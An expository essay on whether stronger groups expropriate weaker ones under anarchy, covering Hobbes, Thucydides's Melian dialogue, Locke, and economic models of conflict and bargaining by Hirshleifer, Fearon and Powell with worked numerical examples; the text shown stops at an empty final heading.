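# Do stronger groups take from weaker ones when no common authority stands over them?

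## The claim and its source in Hobbes

An old claim in political thought holds that when two groups meet with no government or other authority above them both, the stronger takes what the weaker has, whoever they are. The most famous statement of it is in Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, from the late fifth century BC. The best-known theoretical source is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in a condition of war.

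*Anarchy*, in this debate, is a situation in which no authority above the parties can enforce agreements or punish seizure. It does not mean disorder. Two neighbouring states that have kept the peace for a century are still in anarchy if they lack a *common arbiter*, a third party strong enough to settle disputes and enforce the settlement on everyone involved. *Expropriation* is taking another party's resources without its consent, by force or under threat. It may be partial, like an annual tribute, or total, like driving a people off its land. The *stronger party* is the one more likely to win a fight, either because it has more resources or because it uses them more effectively, as when a small army with rifles beats a large one with spears.

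### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that the strong *can* take from the weak. This is close to true by definition, since the stronger party is the one more likely to win a fight. A second version is that the strong have *some reason* to take, because a party that can seize valuable goods gains by doing so, other things being equal. But there is often also a reason not to take, such as the losses expected in a fight, and it can outweigh the reason to take. The boldest version is that the strong always *do* take. A single well-attested case of a strong party that could have taken but held back would refute this version, but not the other two.

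Translators of Thucydides's famous line about the strong and the weak differ on whether it describes what the strong can do or what they actually do. Sententiae Antiquae's *The Strong and the Weak* (2019) sets several English versions side by side. In Rex Warner's, the strong "do what they have the power to do", which leaves open how they use that power. In Benjamin Jowett's, the powerful "exact what they can", which means they do take. Hobbes went further still in his own translation, published in 1629, writing that they "exact as much as they can".

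The claim is also meant to apply "whoever the two are", so it rests on power and incentives, regardless of kinship, shared values or membership of the same species. In the scene the line comes from, Athenian envoys tell the people of a small island that men rule wherever they can by a law of their nature, and that anyone with the same power would do the same. If the envoys are right, we can predict a strong party's conduct without knowing anything about its character.

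### The argument of *Leviathan*, chapter 13

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but never by enough to make anyone safe. The weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind, setting aside science, a skill that very few have. He argues that prudence is only experience, and that people who apply themselves to the same things for the same time gain equal experience. As proof, he offers half-jokingly that everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no surer sign that a thing is equally distributed.

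Hobbes argues that people with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies, because each has a fair chance of getting it by force. Anyone who plants, sows or builds can expect others to come "with forces united" and take what he has produced, perhaps along with his life or liberty. The invader then faces the same danger from someone else.

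Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". The reasonable precaution is to strike first and master as many others as possible, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would gladly live within modest bounds, but they cannot survive for long on defence alone while such people are about, so they strike too. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, as quoted in *A Revised Hobbesian Argument for Conflict Among Humans* (Quintaneiro, 2023), called the first group "dominators" and the second "moderates", and took the dominators to be a minority. The argument holds even if they are, provided that nobody can tell in advance which kind of person he is facing.

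Hobbes's third cause of conflict is glory. People will fight over a word or a smile if they read contempt in it. According to Hobbes, competition makes men invade for gain, diffidence for safety and glory for reputation, so only competition leads them to take something because they want the thing itself.

Hobbes concludes that people without a common power are at war, every man against every man. He counts as war the whole time that people are known to be disposed to fight and there is no assurance that they won't, even when no one is fighting. He compares this to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days and not just a shower or two. Under that threat nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on the proceeds. There is also no property, since each person has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. Hobbes is therefore claiming more than that people have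 some reason to take from each other, but he is not claiming that they always do.

Kavka argued, in a passage that Quintaneiro quotes, that people learn from experience. If everyone were willing to fight but almost nobody ever did, even the timid would eventually stop being afraid and get back to work. So the misery that Hobbes describes requires a good deal of actual violence, and his argument that people are disposed to fight does not by itself show that this violence would occur.

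Hobbes points to his reader's own habits as evidence. The reader arms himself for a journey and locks his doors at night, even in a country with laws and armed officers. Hobbes also cites civil wars to show how people live once a government falls. He asserts that many peoples of America have no government beyond the family, but he knew about them only at second hand. The modern evidence on violence in stateless societies is much better but still in dispute.

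Quintaneiro objects that parents and children, friends and lovers trust one another without a sovereign, so it cannot be inevitable that everyone will come to want to subdue or kill everyone else. The objection succeeds against that universal conclusion, but Hobbes hardly needs one so strong. His argument requires only strangers with something worth stealing, and he himself makes an exception for the concord of small families.

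### When one party is far stronger

In Hobbes's argument, equality gives everyone a hope of winning, so anyone may attack, and it leaves nobody safe, so everyone has cause to attack first. If one party is overwhelmingly stronger, the weak party has little to hope for from an attack, and the strong one has little to fear. Under Hobbes's rule of anticipation, a man masters others only until no power can endanger him. A party already that strong has no reason of safety to attack, unless the weak are gaining strength or a rival might absorb them. Competition and glory remain as motives, but much of Hobbes's explanation for conflict no longer applies. Chapter 13 explains why near-equals fight, but it does not directly cover the strong robbing the weak, which is the case people most often cite it for.

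However, in a passage from chapter 11 that Quintaneiro quotes, Hobbes says that all mankind has a restless desire for "power after power", because nobody can secure what he has without acquiring more. If that holds at every level of strength, nobody ever becomes strong enough to stop acquiring power.

Hobbes discusses extreme inequality in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, where his subject is God. He argues that every man had by nature a right to reign over all the rest. Nobody was strong enough to enforce that right, so safety required everyone to lay it aside and set up a sovereign by consent. If one man had had irresistible power, he would have had no reason to do so, because he could have ruled and defended himself and everyone else "according to his own discretion". Hobbes concludes that dominion belongs naturally to those with irresistible power, and that such power even gives them a right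 to afflict others. His example is God's answer to Job, which appeals to God's power and not to any sin of Job's.

This doctrine concerns what a man of irresistible power has a right to do, not what he will do. Hobbes imagines him defending the others and does not say that he would take everything they have. But the weak have made no pact with him, so they would have no promise to appeal to if he chose to take from them instead.

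### Athens and Melos

Thucydides gives an example, missing from chapter 13, of a strong party speaking openly to a weak one. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers, including allied troops, against the island of Melos. The Melians had stayed neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta until the Athenians plundered their territory. Encyclopedia.com's *Athens and Melos* puts the island's population at not much more than 3,000.

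The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, which in Thucydides's account they call a question only "between equals in power", and they ask the Melians to argue from interest. They demand submission and tribute. In return, the Melians would keep their land, and the envoys add that Athens would gain by not destroying them. When the Melians ask to remain neutral and friendly, the envoys refuse for reasons that have little to do with the island's value. Athens's subjects would take a tolerated neutral as proof of weakness, and independent islanders might do something rash that endangers an empire built on sea power. So all three of Hobbes's motives are present, including safety, even though Athens was stronger, because it feared what its other subjects would conclude as well as what Melos might do.

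The Melians reply that Athens may itself fall one day and will then want a custom of hearing the weak. They warn that attacking one neutral will turn the others into enemies. They also say that numbers do not always decide wars and that Sparta will come to help its colonists. Athens accepted these risks and besieged the city. Sparta did not come, and hunger and treachery inside the walls ended the siege that winter. Thucydides records that the Athenians put the captured men to death, sold the women and children as slaves and later settled five hundred colonists on the island.

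The episode is mixed evidence for the claim. Athens eventually took everything, but only after the Melians refused its offer of a partial expropriation, which Athens thought would serve it better than destroying them. Hobbes's translation, in which the weak "yield to such conditions as they can get", fits the scene better than Richard Crawley's more famous "suffer what they must", because Athens did offer conditions. Even in Crawley's translation, the Athenian envoys say that those who are "moderate towards their inferiors" do best on the whole. Thucydides composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of how a shrewd observer understood Athenian policy than of what anyone said on Melos.

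### Locke's reply

John Locke agreed with Hobbes that independent rulers have no judge above them, but denied that this puts them at war. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) describes a state of nature with a law, known through reason, that nobody ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty or possessions. Everyone may punish those who break it. Promises also bind, even between a Swiss and an Indian bargaining in the woods of America, because the duty to keep one's word belongs to people as human beings and not as members of a society.

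Locke distinguishes war from the absence of government, whereas Hobbes seems to equate them in chapter 31, where he calls the natural condition both "Anarchy" and "the condition of Warre". For Locke, war begins with force, or a declared design of force, against someone's person. It can therefore break out under a government, as when a robber attacks and the law cannot arrive in time, and it can be absent where there is no government.

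Locke concedes that people who judge their own cases favor themselves and take revenge too far, and that even the smallest difference is apt to end in war where nobody has authority to decide it. Once begun, war continues until the aggressor offers peace and repairs the wrong, whereas under a government it ends when the force stops and the courts take over. Locke shows that war does not follow logically from anarchy, but he does little to show whether strong parties in fact obey the law of nature. A right to punish does little for a weak victim unless others help punish the aggressor.

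Locke's reply is also less general than the claim it answers. He limits equality to "creatures of the same species and rank" and says that people may not use one another as they use "the inferior ranks of creatures". He permits the use of animals but forbids destroying them needlessly. Anyone outside the species has no equal claim under his law. David Hume later made a similar exception, based on strength, for creatures too weak to make their resentment felt.

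### From individuals to groups

The equality Hobbes sees among individuals depends on facts about human bodies. Even the strongest man has to sleep, and a weak man with a knife can kill him then. A city, by contrast, can post a watch while the rest of its people sleep, put its grain behind walls and replace a dead general. Hobbes does not draw this contrast himself, but chapter 13 describes both a householder locking his doors and kings who face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. The kings are in anarchy and in a posture of war, but Hobbes says this does not produce the misery that individuals suffer without a common authority, because kings uphold the industry of their subjects.

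Groups can protect their own members from the worst of anarchy even when no common authority stands over the groups. But moving from individuals to groups undermines Hobbes's premise of equality. He argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by stealth or by joining with others. Hardly any two adults differ in strength as much as Athens and Melos did, and no Melian could have ended the Athenian threat by killing one person in secret. Stealth is much less useful between groups, which leaves the weak more dependent on allies. This helps explain why the Melians talk so much about Sparta, which they hoped would come to their aid.

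Groups do not leave one another alone either. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that small families once robbed one another as a trade and considered it honourable, though they spared lives and farming tools. He says that cities and kingdoms, which he calls greater families, now enlarge their dominions on any pretext of danger. In his view, a group is strong enough to be secure when its enemy's advantage is not so obvious that it tempts the enemy to attack. This does not require equal strength, so a small state can sometimes be secure against a large one.

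Groups also have a weakness that individuals lack, because their members want different things. The Melian magistrates would not let the Athenian envoys address the people, and the envoys concluded that the magistrates feared the people might be persuaded. Later, some people inside the city betrayed it. Division can also restrain an attacker. Quintaneiro, who thinks Hobbes's case is stronger for groups than for individuals, points out that people who hate different enemies do not readily unite against one of them.

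Quintaneiro's own argument is that everyone loves some group, and that most people believe their group would flourish best if some other group were dead or enslaved. The support for this belief is largely invented examples, which leave out what a living, free neighbour might sell, invent or add to a common defence. Even if the premises hold, they show only that people have a strong desire, which other desires can outweigh. Quintaneiro concedes this, accepting that a country with an even chance of losing the war may be wise not to attack.

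## When fighting pays better than producing

Whether a strong party gains by taking depends partly on how much it loses in the process. In the simplest formal models of this choice, economists assume it loses nothing.

### When taking costs nothing

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, imagine a society in which everyone is ranked by strength. The ranking never changes and everyone knows it. A stronger person can take anything a weaker one has without losing anything. People have different tastes, and each can consume only a limited amount. A division of the goods is a *jungle equilibrium* if nobody wants anything they could take from a weaker person or from the unclaimed goods.

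Such an equilibrium results when the strongest person picks the best bundle he can consume, the second strongest picks from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Nobody will disturb the result, because each person could already have picked anything that weaker people now hold. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that under fairly standard assumptions about tastes this is the only equilibrium. They also give an example with as many houses as people, where each person can use just one. The strongest gets his favourite, the next gets his favourite among the rest, and so on until the weakest gets the last house.

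The equilibrium is also efficient, in the economist's sense that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. That is a low standard, because an outcome can meet it and still leave someone with nothing. Suppose three people find ten sacks of grain and each can eat six. The strongest takes six, the second takes four and the third starves. This is efficient because any grain for the third would have to come from someone who wants it. Piccione and Rubinstein chose the model partly to make a point about markets, which economists often praise for the same property. In another of their examples, a chief owns all the houses, wants only gold, and sells to merchants who have different amounts of it. The richest merchant gets the house that the strongest would have seized in the jungle. In his closing comments, Rubinstein calls the paper a rhetorical exercise and says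 he is not arguing for the jungle.

"Equilibrium in the Jungle" models a world where the strong take what they want from the weak, who keep only what stronger people cannot use. The weak keep anything at all because the model limits how much each person can consume. The paper concedes that without this limit, the strongest person would get everything. It defends the limit as realistic for basic needs, but agrees that people also want wealth for influence and status, and that this desire has no obvious bound. A group that wants land for security or glory, the motives Hobbes added to gain, may have no such limit either.

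The model leaves out most of the other things that might restrain a strong party. The weak cannot combine against the strong, nobody needs resources to become or stay strong, and in the basic version the supply of goods is fixed, whatever happens to the people who would have produced them. Rubinstein argues that taking without using up resources is less far-fetched than it sounds, because a weaker person who knows he would lose may hand over his goods without resisting. But the strong person must still maintain the strength that makes resistance hopeless, and in most of the world that takes a lot of resources.

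### When fighting uses up resources

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote that people can make a living by producing and exchanging goods or by appropriating what others produce. Production adds to total wealth, whereas conflict only redistributes it and uses some of it up in the process. Even people who prefer peace have to divide their effort between production and conflict, because they need to defend what they make.

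Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, studied how two sides would strike this balance. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a later guide to the model with the same title, sets out its equations. Each side splits its resources R between productive effort E and fighting effort F. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and they divide the pool by a *contest success function*, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize:

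p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

In this formula, p1 is side 1's share, and m is *decisiveness*, which measures how much a small lead in fighting effort raises the share won. If side 1 puts in twice as much fighting effort as side 2, it gets about 59% of the pool when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 80% when m is 2. Decisiveness depends on military technology. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) suggests that it was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

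Suppose that m is 1, that one unit of productive effort makes one unit of output, and that side 1 has 70 units of resources while side 2 has 30. With secure property neither side would spend anything on fighting, and they would end up with 70 and 30. Under anarchy the pool is 100 − F1 − F2. An extra unit of fighting raises side 1's share of the pool by F2/(F1 + F2)². It also takes one unit out of the pool, and side 1 would have received F1/(F1 + F2) of that unit. Side 1 therefore stops adding to its forces when the gain equals the loss:

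F2 × (100 − F1 − F2) = F1 × (F1 + F2)

Side 2's condition is the same with F1 and F2 swapped, and both hold only when each side spends 25 on fighting. The pool is then 50, and each side receives 25, so the richer side loses its whole lead. Compared with secure property, the poorer side is worse off by only 5 units and the richer side by 45.

The split of resources does not affect the result because the two conditions include only the total of 100. A unit of fighting takes no less away from production for the rich side than for the poor one, and wins the rich side no more. The rich side has more left to put into production, but its output goes into a pool that both sides can take from. Hirshleifer used the term *paradox of power* for the way a poorer party often gains on a richer one because fighting is relatively more worthwhile for the poorer party.

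The effect has limits. If side 2 had only 10 units against 90, it could not put 25 into fighting, so it would put in all 10 and produce nothing. Side 1 would then put in about 21.6 and take 68% of the pool. Its lead would shrink from nine to one to roughly two to one, and side 2 would more than double its income, all of it taken from what side 1 produced. Hirshleifer also found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when decisiveness (m) is high enough. In the example with 70 and 30, m must be nearly 4. At exactly 4, the richer side takes 71% of the pool, slightly more than its original share of resources, but so much has gone into fighting that the pool is down to about 32.

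### Wealth, productivity and skill at fighting

In the model, a large lead in fighting effectiveness lets one side take nearly all of the pool, even though a lead in wealth of more than two to one brought the richer side no advantage. If both sides have 50 units, m stays at 1, and each unit of side 1's fighting effort counts for 100 of side 2's, then side 1's share is 100F1/(100F1 + F2). The same conditions as before imply that side 2 spends ten times as much on fighting as side 1, about 45.5 units against 4.5, but side 1 still takes about 91% of the pool. Side 2, which started with half of all resources, ends up with less than a tenth of its original 50 units.

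As long as neither side runs out of resources, the ratio of the two shares is the square root of the ratio of effectiveness, so a hundredfold advantage gives a share only ten times as large. Side 2 makes up part of the gap by arming heavily, because it knows it will lose most of what it produces and so has little reason to produce.

Side 1 also gains less than its victim loses. It ends up with about 45.5 units, but would have had 50 if property were secure. However effective it becomes, it cannot get more than 50 in this example, because the pool is only 50. It could do better if side 2 disarmed, went back to work and paid tribute, provided that each could trust the other to keep the bargain.

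Being better at production has the opposite effect to being better at fighting. Skaperdas shows that in this simple model the more productive side arms less, because it gives up more output for each unit it moves into arms, so it is less likely to win. If side 1 can produce four times as much as side 2 with the same effort, and both start with 50, side 1 gets only a third of the pool.

| Resources and advantage (m = 1 unless stated) | Fighting effort | Final income | Income with secure property |
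|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 70 and 30 |
| 90 and 10 | 21.6 and 10 | 46.8 and 21.6 | 90 and 10 |
| 70 and 30, with m = 4 | 37.6 and 30 | 23.1 and 9.4 | 70 and 30 |
| 50 and 50, side 1 fights 100 times as effectively | 4.5 and 45.5 | 45.5 and 4.5 | 50 and 50 |
| 50 and 50, side 1 produces 4 times as effectively | 20.8 and 41.7 | 41.7 and 83.3 | 200 and 50 |

Skaperdas finds the pattern in the history of Central Asia, whose poor tribal federations repeatedly conquered richer settled states from Rome to China. The medieval Arab historian Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history on such conquests. He argued that the conquerors grow soft and fall to the next invaders from the steppe. Skaperdas also cites Gonzalez, who found conditions under which a country would refuse a better technology even if it were free, because adopting it would weaken the country's position in the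 contest.

A party that is better at both producing and fighting gets an intermediate result. If side 1 is twice as good as side 2 at both, the two advantages cancel and it receives exactly half the pool. If it is a hundred times as good at both, side 2 runs out of resources to arm with, and side 1 takes about 90%. Even then, side 2's tenth is worth about nine times what it could have produced alone, because the formula assumes that all of side 1's output can be taken. This assumption overstates the weaker side's share, since a party a hundred times as good at fighting could probably keep much of its wealth out of its neighbour's reach.

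Researchers dispute how far the paradox of power holds outside the simple model. Skaperdas himself warns against taking it literally, noting that extra resources bring extra power under a wide set of conditions once the sides dislike risk or produce different goods that are worth more together. Both conditions are common. *The paradox of power revisited* models people who fight over shares inside their group and cooperate against other groups. Unproductive individuals do well inside the group, as in Hirshleifer's model, but the more productive group usually conquers the less productive one because it can mobilise resources for war more easily. Hausken (2012), in *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups*, likewise finds that the paradox can arise between groups but is more often absent.

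These objections matter here because the old claim is about groups. Hirshleifer's model treats each side as a single decision-maker and assumes both face the same cost per unit of arms. A rich state that can tax, borrow and build roads may not fit that description. So the safer conclusion is that wealth does not automatically let a group take from a poorer one. Whether it does depends on how easily the group can turn wealth into force.

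### When a lead grows from one fight to the next

In the examples so far, the two sides fight over output and then consume it, so winning a large share one year doesn't give a side more resources the next. In a war over land, the winner can use the captured land to feed its next army.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, analysed conflict in which each side divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting to enlarge or defend them. He described anarchy as a "spontaneous order" that can be stable but is fragile. He argued that it lasts only if fighting is indecisive enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

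In a simplified example, two groups fight every year over a fixed stretch of land, and each spends the same fraction of its land's yield on fighting. One group starts with four times as much land as the other, so it puts in four times the effort. If decisiveness (m) is 0.5, its lead shrinks: it holds twice as much land as its rival after one year, 1.4 times as much after two and 1.2 times as much after three. If m is 1.5, its lead grows to 8 times as much land after one year, 23 times after two and more than 100 times after three. If m is exactly 1, the lead stays the same, but a group that spends even a slightly larger fraction on fighting than its rival keeps growing until the rival has nothing left.

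So if decisiveness is too high, two independent groups cannot both last, and one of them ends up with nearly everything. This is close to the claim that the strong take what the weak have, and it would hold even if the two groups were equally greedy and equally well organised. Hirshleifer says that anarchy may give way to a more organised system such as a hierarchy, which a dominant group creates if it keeps the defeated as subjects.

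The second condition can fail even when the sides are evenly matched. In the example with resources of 70 and 30, each side ended up with 25. If each group needed 30 units to feed its people, neither could carry on like this. One of them would have to move away, die out or submit to someone's rule. Poverty can therefore end anarchy without conquest, and a technology that makes fighting use up more of both sides' resources can lead to this.

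Hirshleifer describes a second way for anarchy to dissolve, into what he calls *amorphy*, where nobody holds any resources to defend, so the strong have very little to take. Fish in the open sea, for example, eat on the move because their food is too scattered and fleeting to be worth guarding. In true anarchy, by contrast, contenders do hold and defend resources. His examples range from rival states and Prohibition-era gangs to elephant seals fighting over females.

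Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the breaking point in Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness of about 1, but finds that it disappears once the model allows for collective action problems. Each member of a group would like the others to do the fighting, so groups do not put all their resources into it. A mixture of fighting and production then remains stable even at high decisiveness and with strict income requirements, although it becomes easier to disrupt as decisiveness rises. If Hausken is right, disunity inside strong groups helps protect weak ones, and weak groups would have the least of this protection against a strong group whose members all cooperate.

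### Laboratory tests

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. The subjects divided their resources between production and conflict, as in the 1991 model. The experimenters compared the subjects' choices with the *Nash equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given what the other is doing, as in the worked examples above. They also compared them with a cooperative outcome, in which subjects would fight less and share a larger total.

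The results overwhelmingly favoured the Nash equilibrium and supported the paradox of power, which is a feature of that equilibrium. Subjects showed some drift towards cooperation, which was stronger among those who kept the same partner throughout than among those who met a new one each round, and stronger in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. When one partner fought less than the theory predicts, the other tended to do so too. Durham and colleagues interpret this as people learning to cooperate.

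Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found a larger effect of repetition in experiments on a similar game. When the same people met repeatedly, they put considerably less effort into taking from each other, because some groups stopped fighting altogether. These groups often fought a good deal before they stopped, and a player who wanted peace had to send a costly signal first. This matters for groups that live next to each other for generations, but it helps little in a first encounter, when the weaker side may not survive long enough to reach peace with the stronger one.

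Both experiments test how people respond to incentives the experimenter set. They are good evidence that ordinary people will arm and take when it pays, and that poorer subjects don't simply give up. They can't show how decisive real wars are, or whether all real states face the same costs of arming.

In *Ruling the Roost*, Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024) studied whether power accumulates when winners can use what they have won to win again. They put 456 students in Singapore into groups of six to play a 30-round game. Each chicken in the game represented a position of power. It lived for five rounds and laid two eggs per round, which the students exchanged for money at the end. In every round but the last, the group elected a player to receive a newborn chicken. Each player chose whether to run or vote, and the computer picked one voter at random, whose choice decided the election.

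In one version of the game, which 330 of the students played, candidates could promise the eggs laid that round to the deciding voter. Akerlof and colleagues call this *patronage*. In the other version, candidates had nothing to offer. The theory predicts that with patronage the first winner will go on to win everything, because his rivals have no chickens and so no eggs to promise. Voters as a group would do better if they sometimes backed a poorer challenger to keep the contest competitive, but each gains more by taking the biggest offer.

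Power accumulated with patronage, when winners could spend the proceeds on supporters. The most successful player in a group won 49.5% of the chickens on average and the least successful 2.1%. Without patronage, the figures were 20.2% and 12.8%. To check whether skill explained this, Akerlof and colleagues compared candidates who had tied in an election, where chance alone picked the winner. With patronage, winning such a tie raised a player's chance of winning later elections by 12.8 percentage points. Without patronage, it lowered that chance by 6.9 points, because voters tended to favour candidates who had fewer chickens.

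But accumulation fell well short of the theory's prediction. Akerlof and colleagues call a player a lord if he owns at least four of the five living chickens. With patronage, there was a lord in 40% of rounds, but the average reign lasted about 10 rounds rather than the predicted 25. Other players stood against lords in 88% of the elections in which a lord ran, although the theory predicts no challengers. Lords gave away 35% of their eggs in pledges, while the theory predicts they would give away none. Generosity seems to explain only a little of the shortfall, since just 16% of reigns ended because the lord chose not to run. Another 70% ended with the lord making the largest offer and losing anyway, as many voters turned down eggs to bring down someone who had grown too powerful.

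This evidence is about elections and applies only partly to anarchy. Players could not seize chickens, and the computer made winners pay what they had promised and lords accept defeat, so the players had a common arbiter. Real opposition should be rarer than it was in the laboratory, because a soldier who deserts a warlord may lose his life, while a voter who rejected a lord risked a few eggs. On the other hand, a warlord who pays his followers with plunder has to trust them to stay loyal, since no arbiter will enforce the bargain.

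## Bargaining under threat and the record among states

In Hirshleifer's models, each side decides how much to arm, and the two never negotiate. Real groups can negotiate before they fight, and a strong group can often get most of what it wants just by threatening. Athens tried this at Melos, demanding tribute before laying siege.

### Why a threat is often enough

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why groups go to war when both lose something by fighting and could avoid those losses by agreeing on a settlement beforehand. Suppose two groups dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of farmland. The stronger group would win a war with probability 0.8, the winner would take the whole prize, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the strong side and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the weak side. Any split that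 gives the strong side between 0.7 and 0.9 is better than war for both sides. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. Its width, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

Now suppose the weak side starts with half the land. The strong side can push the border forward until it holds 0.9 of the land, and the weak side is better off accepting this than fighting. The weak side then loses four-fifths of its land without a war. A long peace between unequal neighbours therefore doesn't show that the strong one has refrained from taking land.

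How much the weak side loses depends partly on which side has to decide whether to start a war. In Fearon's model, the strong side seizes what it likes and the weak side must either fight or accept the loss, so the strong side gets 0.9. In one of the models in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, the side that wants to keep its territory makes the offer, and it concedes only the 0.7 that its opponent could expect from a war. In Powell's version, the weak side also gains if it can raise the strong side's costs of war. If those costs were 0.4, the strong side could expect only 0.4 from fighting, and a weak side that held half the land could safely refuse to give up any. This protection fails in Fearon's version because the strong side has already occupied the land. The weak side would have to start the war, and only its own costs matter to that choice.

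The bargaining range exists under the fairly mild assumptions that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thought that a prize like a throne might be an exception, although he doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible. Powell showed that even then the two sides could do better by drawing lots, with an 80% chance for the strong side, and avoiding the losses of war. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the prize.

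### Bluffing and false confidence

A deal may be impossible if the two sides disagree about their relative strength. In the example, if the weak side believes it has an even chance of winning, it will demand at least 0.4. The strong side still wants at least 0.7, and there isn't enough to satisfy both.

Fearon's historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own untested army had improved. Its government was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians would make no real concessions to a country they did not expect to attack them. Japan could not talk them out of their confidence, because they had no reason to believe boasts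 about the Japanese army and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

War can also happen when the two sides agree about their strength but one does not know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the weak side puts the harm it would suffer from war at 0.1, and a 25% chance that it puts it at only 0.02. If the strong side demands 0.82, the weak side will give way in either case. If the strong side demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 three times out of four and a war worth 0.7 to it the fourth time, for an average of 0.85. So it makes the bigger demand and accepts a one in four risk of war. Asking the weak side wouldn't help, because it would claim to mind war little in either case.

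In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because Germany's leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to take steps that a bluffer would find too risky, such as mobilising its army, and these can lead to war. Fearon suggests that a small group may even fight a war it expects to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to show that it is hard to subdue.

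But ignorance explains some wars poorly. Fearon admits he knows of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness in a crisis as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. Powell points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually know each other's strength quite well. He also argues that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned what he wanted. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to a deal, learning more should have made one easier to reach.

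### Attacking before power shifts

A deal can fail even when both sides know everything that matters. A *commitment problem* exists when a deal would benefit both sides but nothing would hold one of them to it later.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war still lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The strong side would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.3 next year, because its rival is arming. Whoever wins a war this year gets the prize in both years. Fighting this year is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the strong side.

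If the strong side keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year its rival would win a war with probability 0.7, so the rival could expect 0.6 from fighting and would not settle for less. That leaves at most 0.4 for the side that used to be stronger. Peace is worth at most 1.4 to that side, so it attacks now, even if its rival offers to hand over everything this year.

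War leaves the rival with only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 over the two years. If the two sides instead agreed that the strong side would receive 1 this year and 0.6 next year, and the rival the remaining 0.4, each would do better by 0.1 than in a war. But both know from the start that next year the rival would be strong enough to insist on at least 0.6 and would have no reason to keep its promise to take only 0.4.

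In this example the strong side attacks only if its chance of winning next year will be lower than 0.4. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save. Here, the amount the rival could secure by fighting rises by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, while avoiding war saves only 0.2.

Fearon argues that a strong side may attack a rising rival because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival has grown stronger. It need not be greedier than the rival or expect the rival to attack later. Even a party with overwhelming power may attack for this reason if its lead is about to disappear. A strong party whose lead is secure has no such motive, but it can still use threats to take most of what the weak have.

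The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

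Concessions can shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Their refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

Powell reports from Fearon's later work that the two sides never fight if each small concession makes the strong side only slightly stronger. The strong side takes one slice of territory after another, and each time the weak side is no worse off giving way than fighting. War comes only when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, would cause a sudden jump in the strong side's power. Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, losing the pass would have to raise the strong side's chance of winning by at least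 11 percentage points to guarantee a fight. So the weak side can lose nearly everything without a war, and a strong side that understands this will keep its demands small.

Powell also describes a reason to attack that requires no shift in power. A strong state may be able to deter its neighbour for ever, but only by paying for a large army every year, and a war that removes the threat may be cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force Americans to ask whether they had a duty to start a war at the best moment.

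### Fear of a first strike

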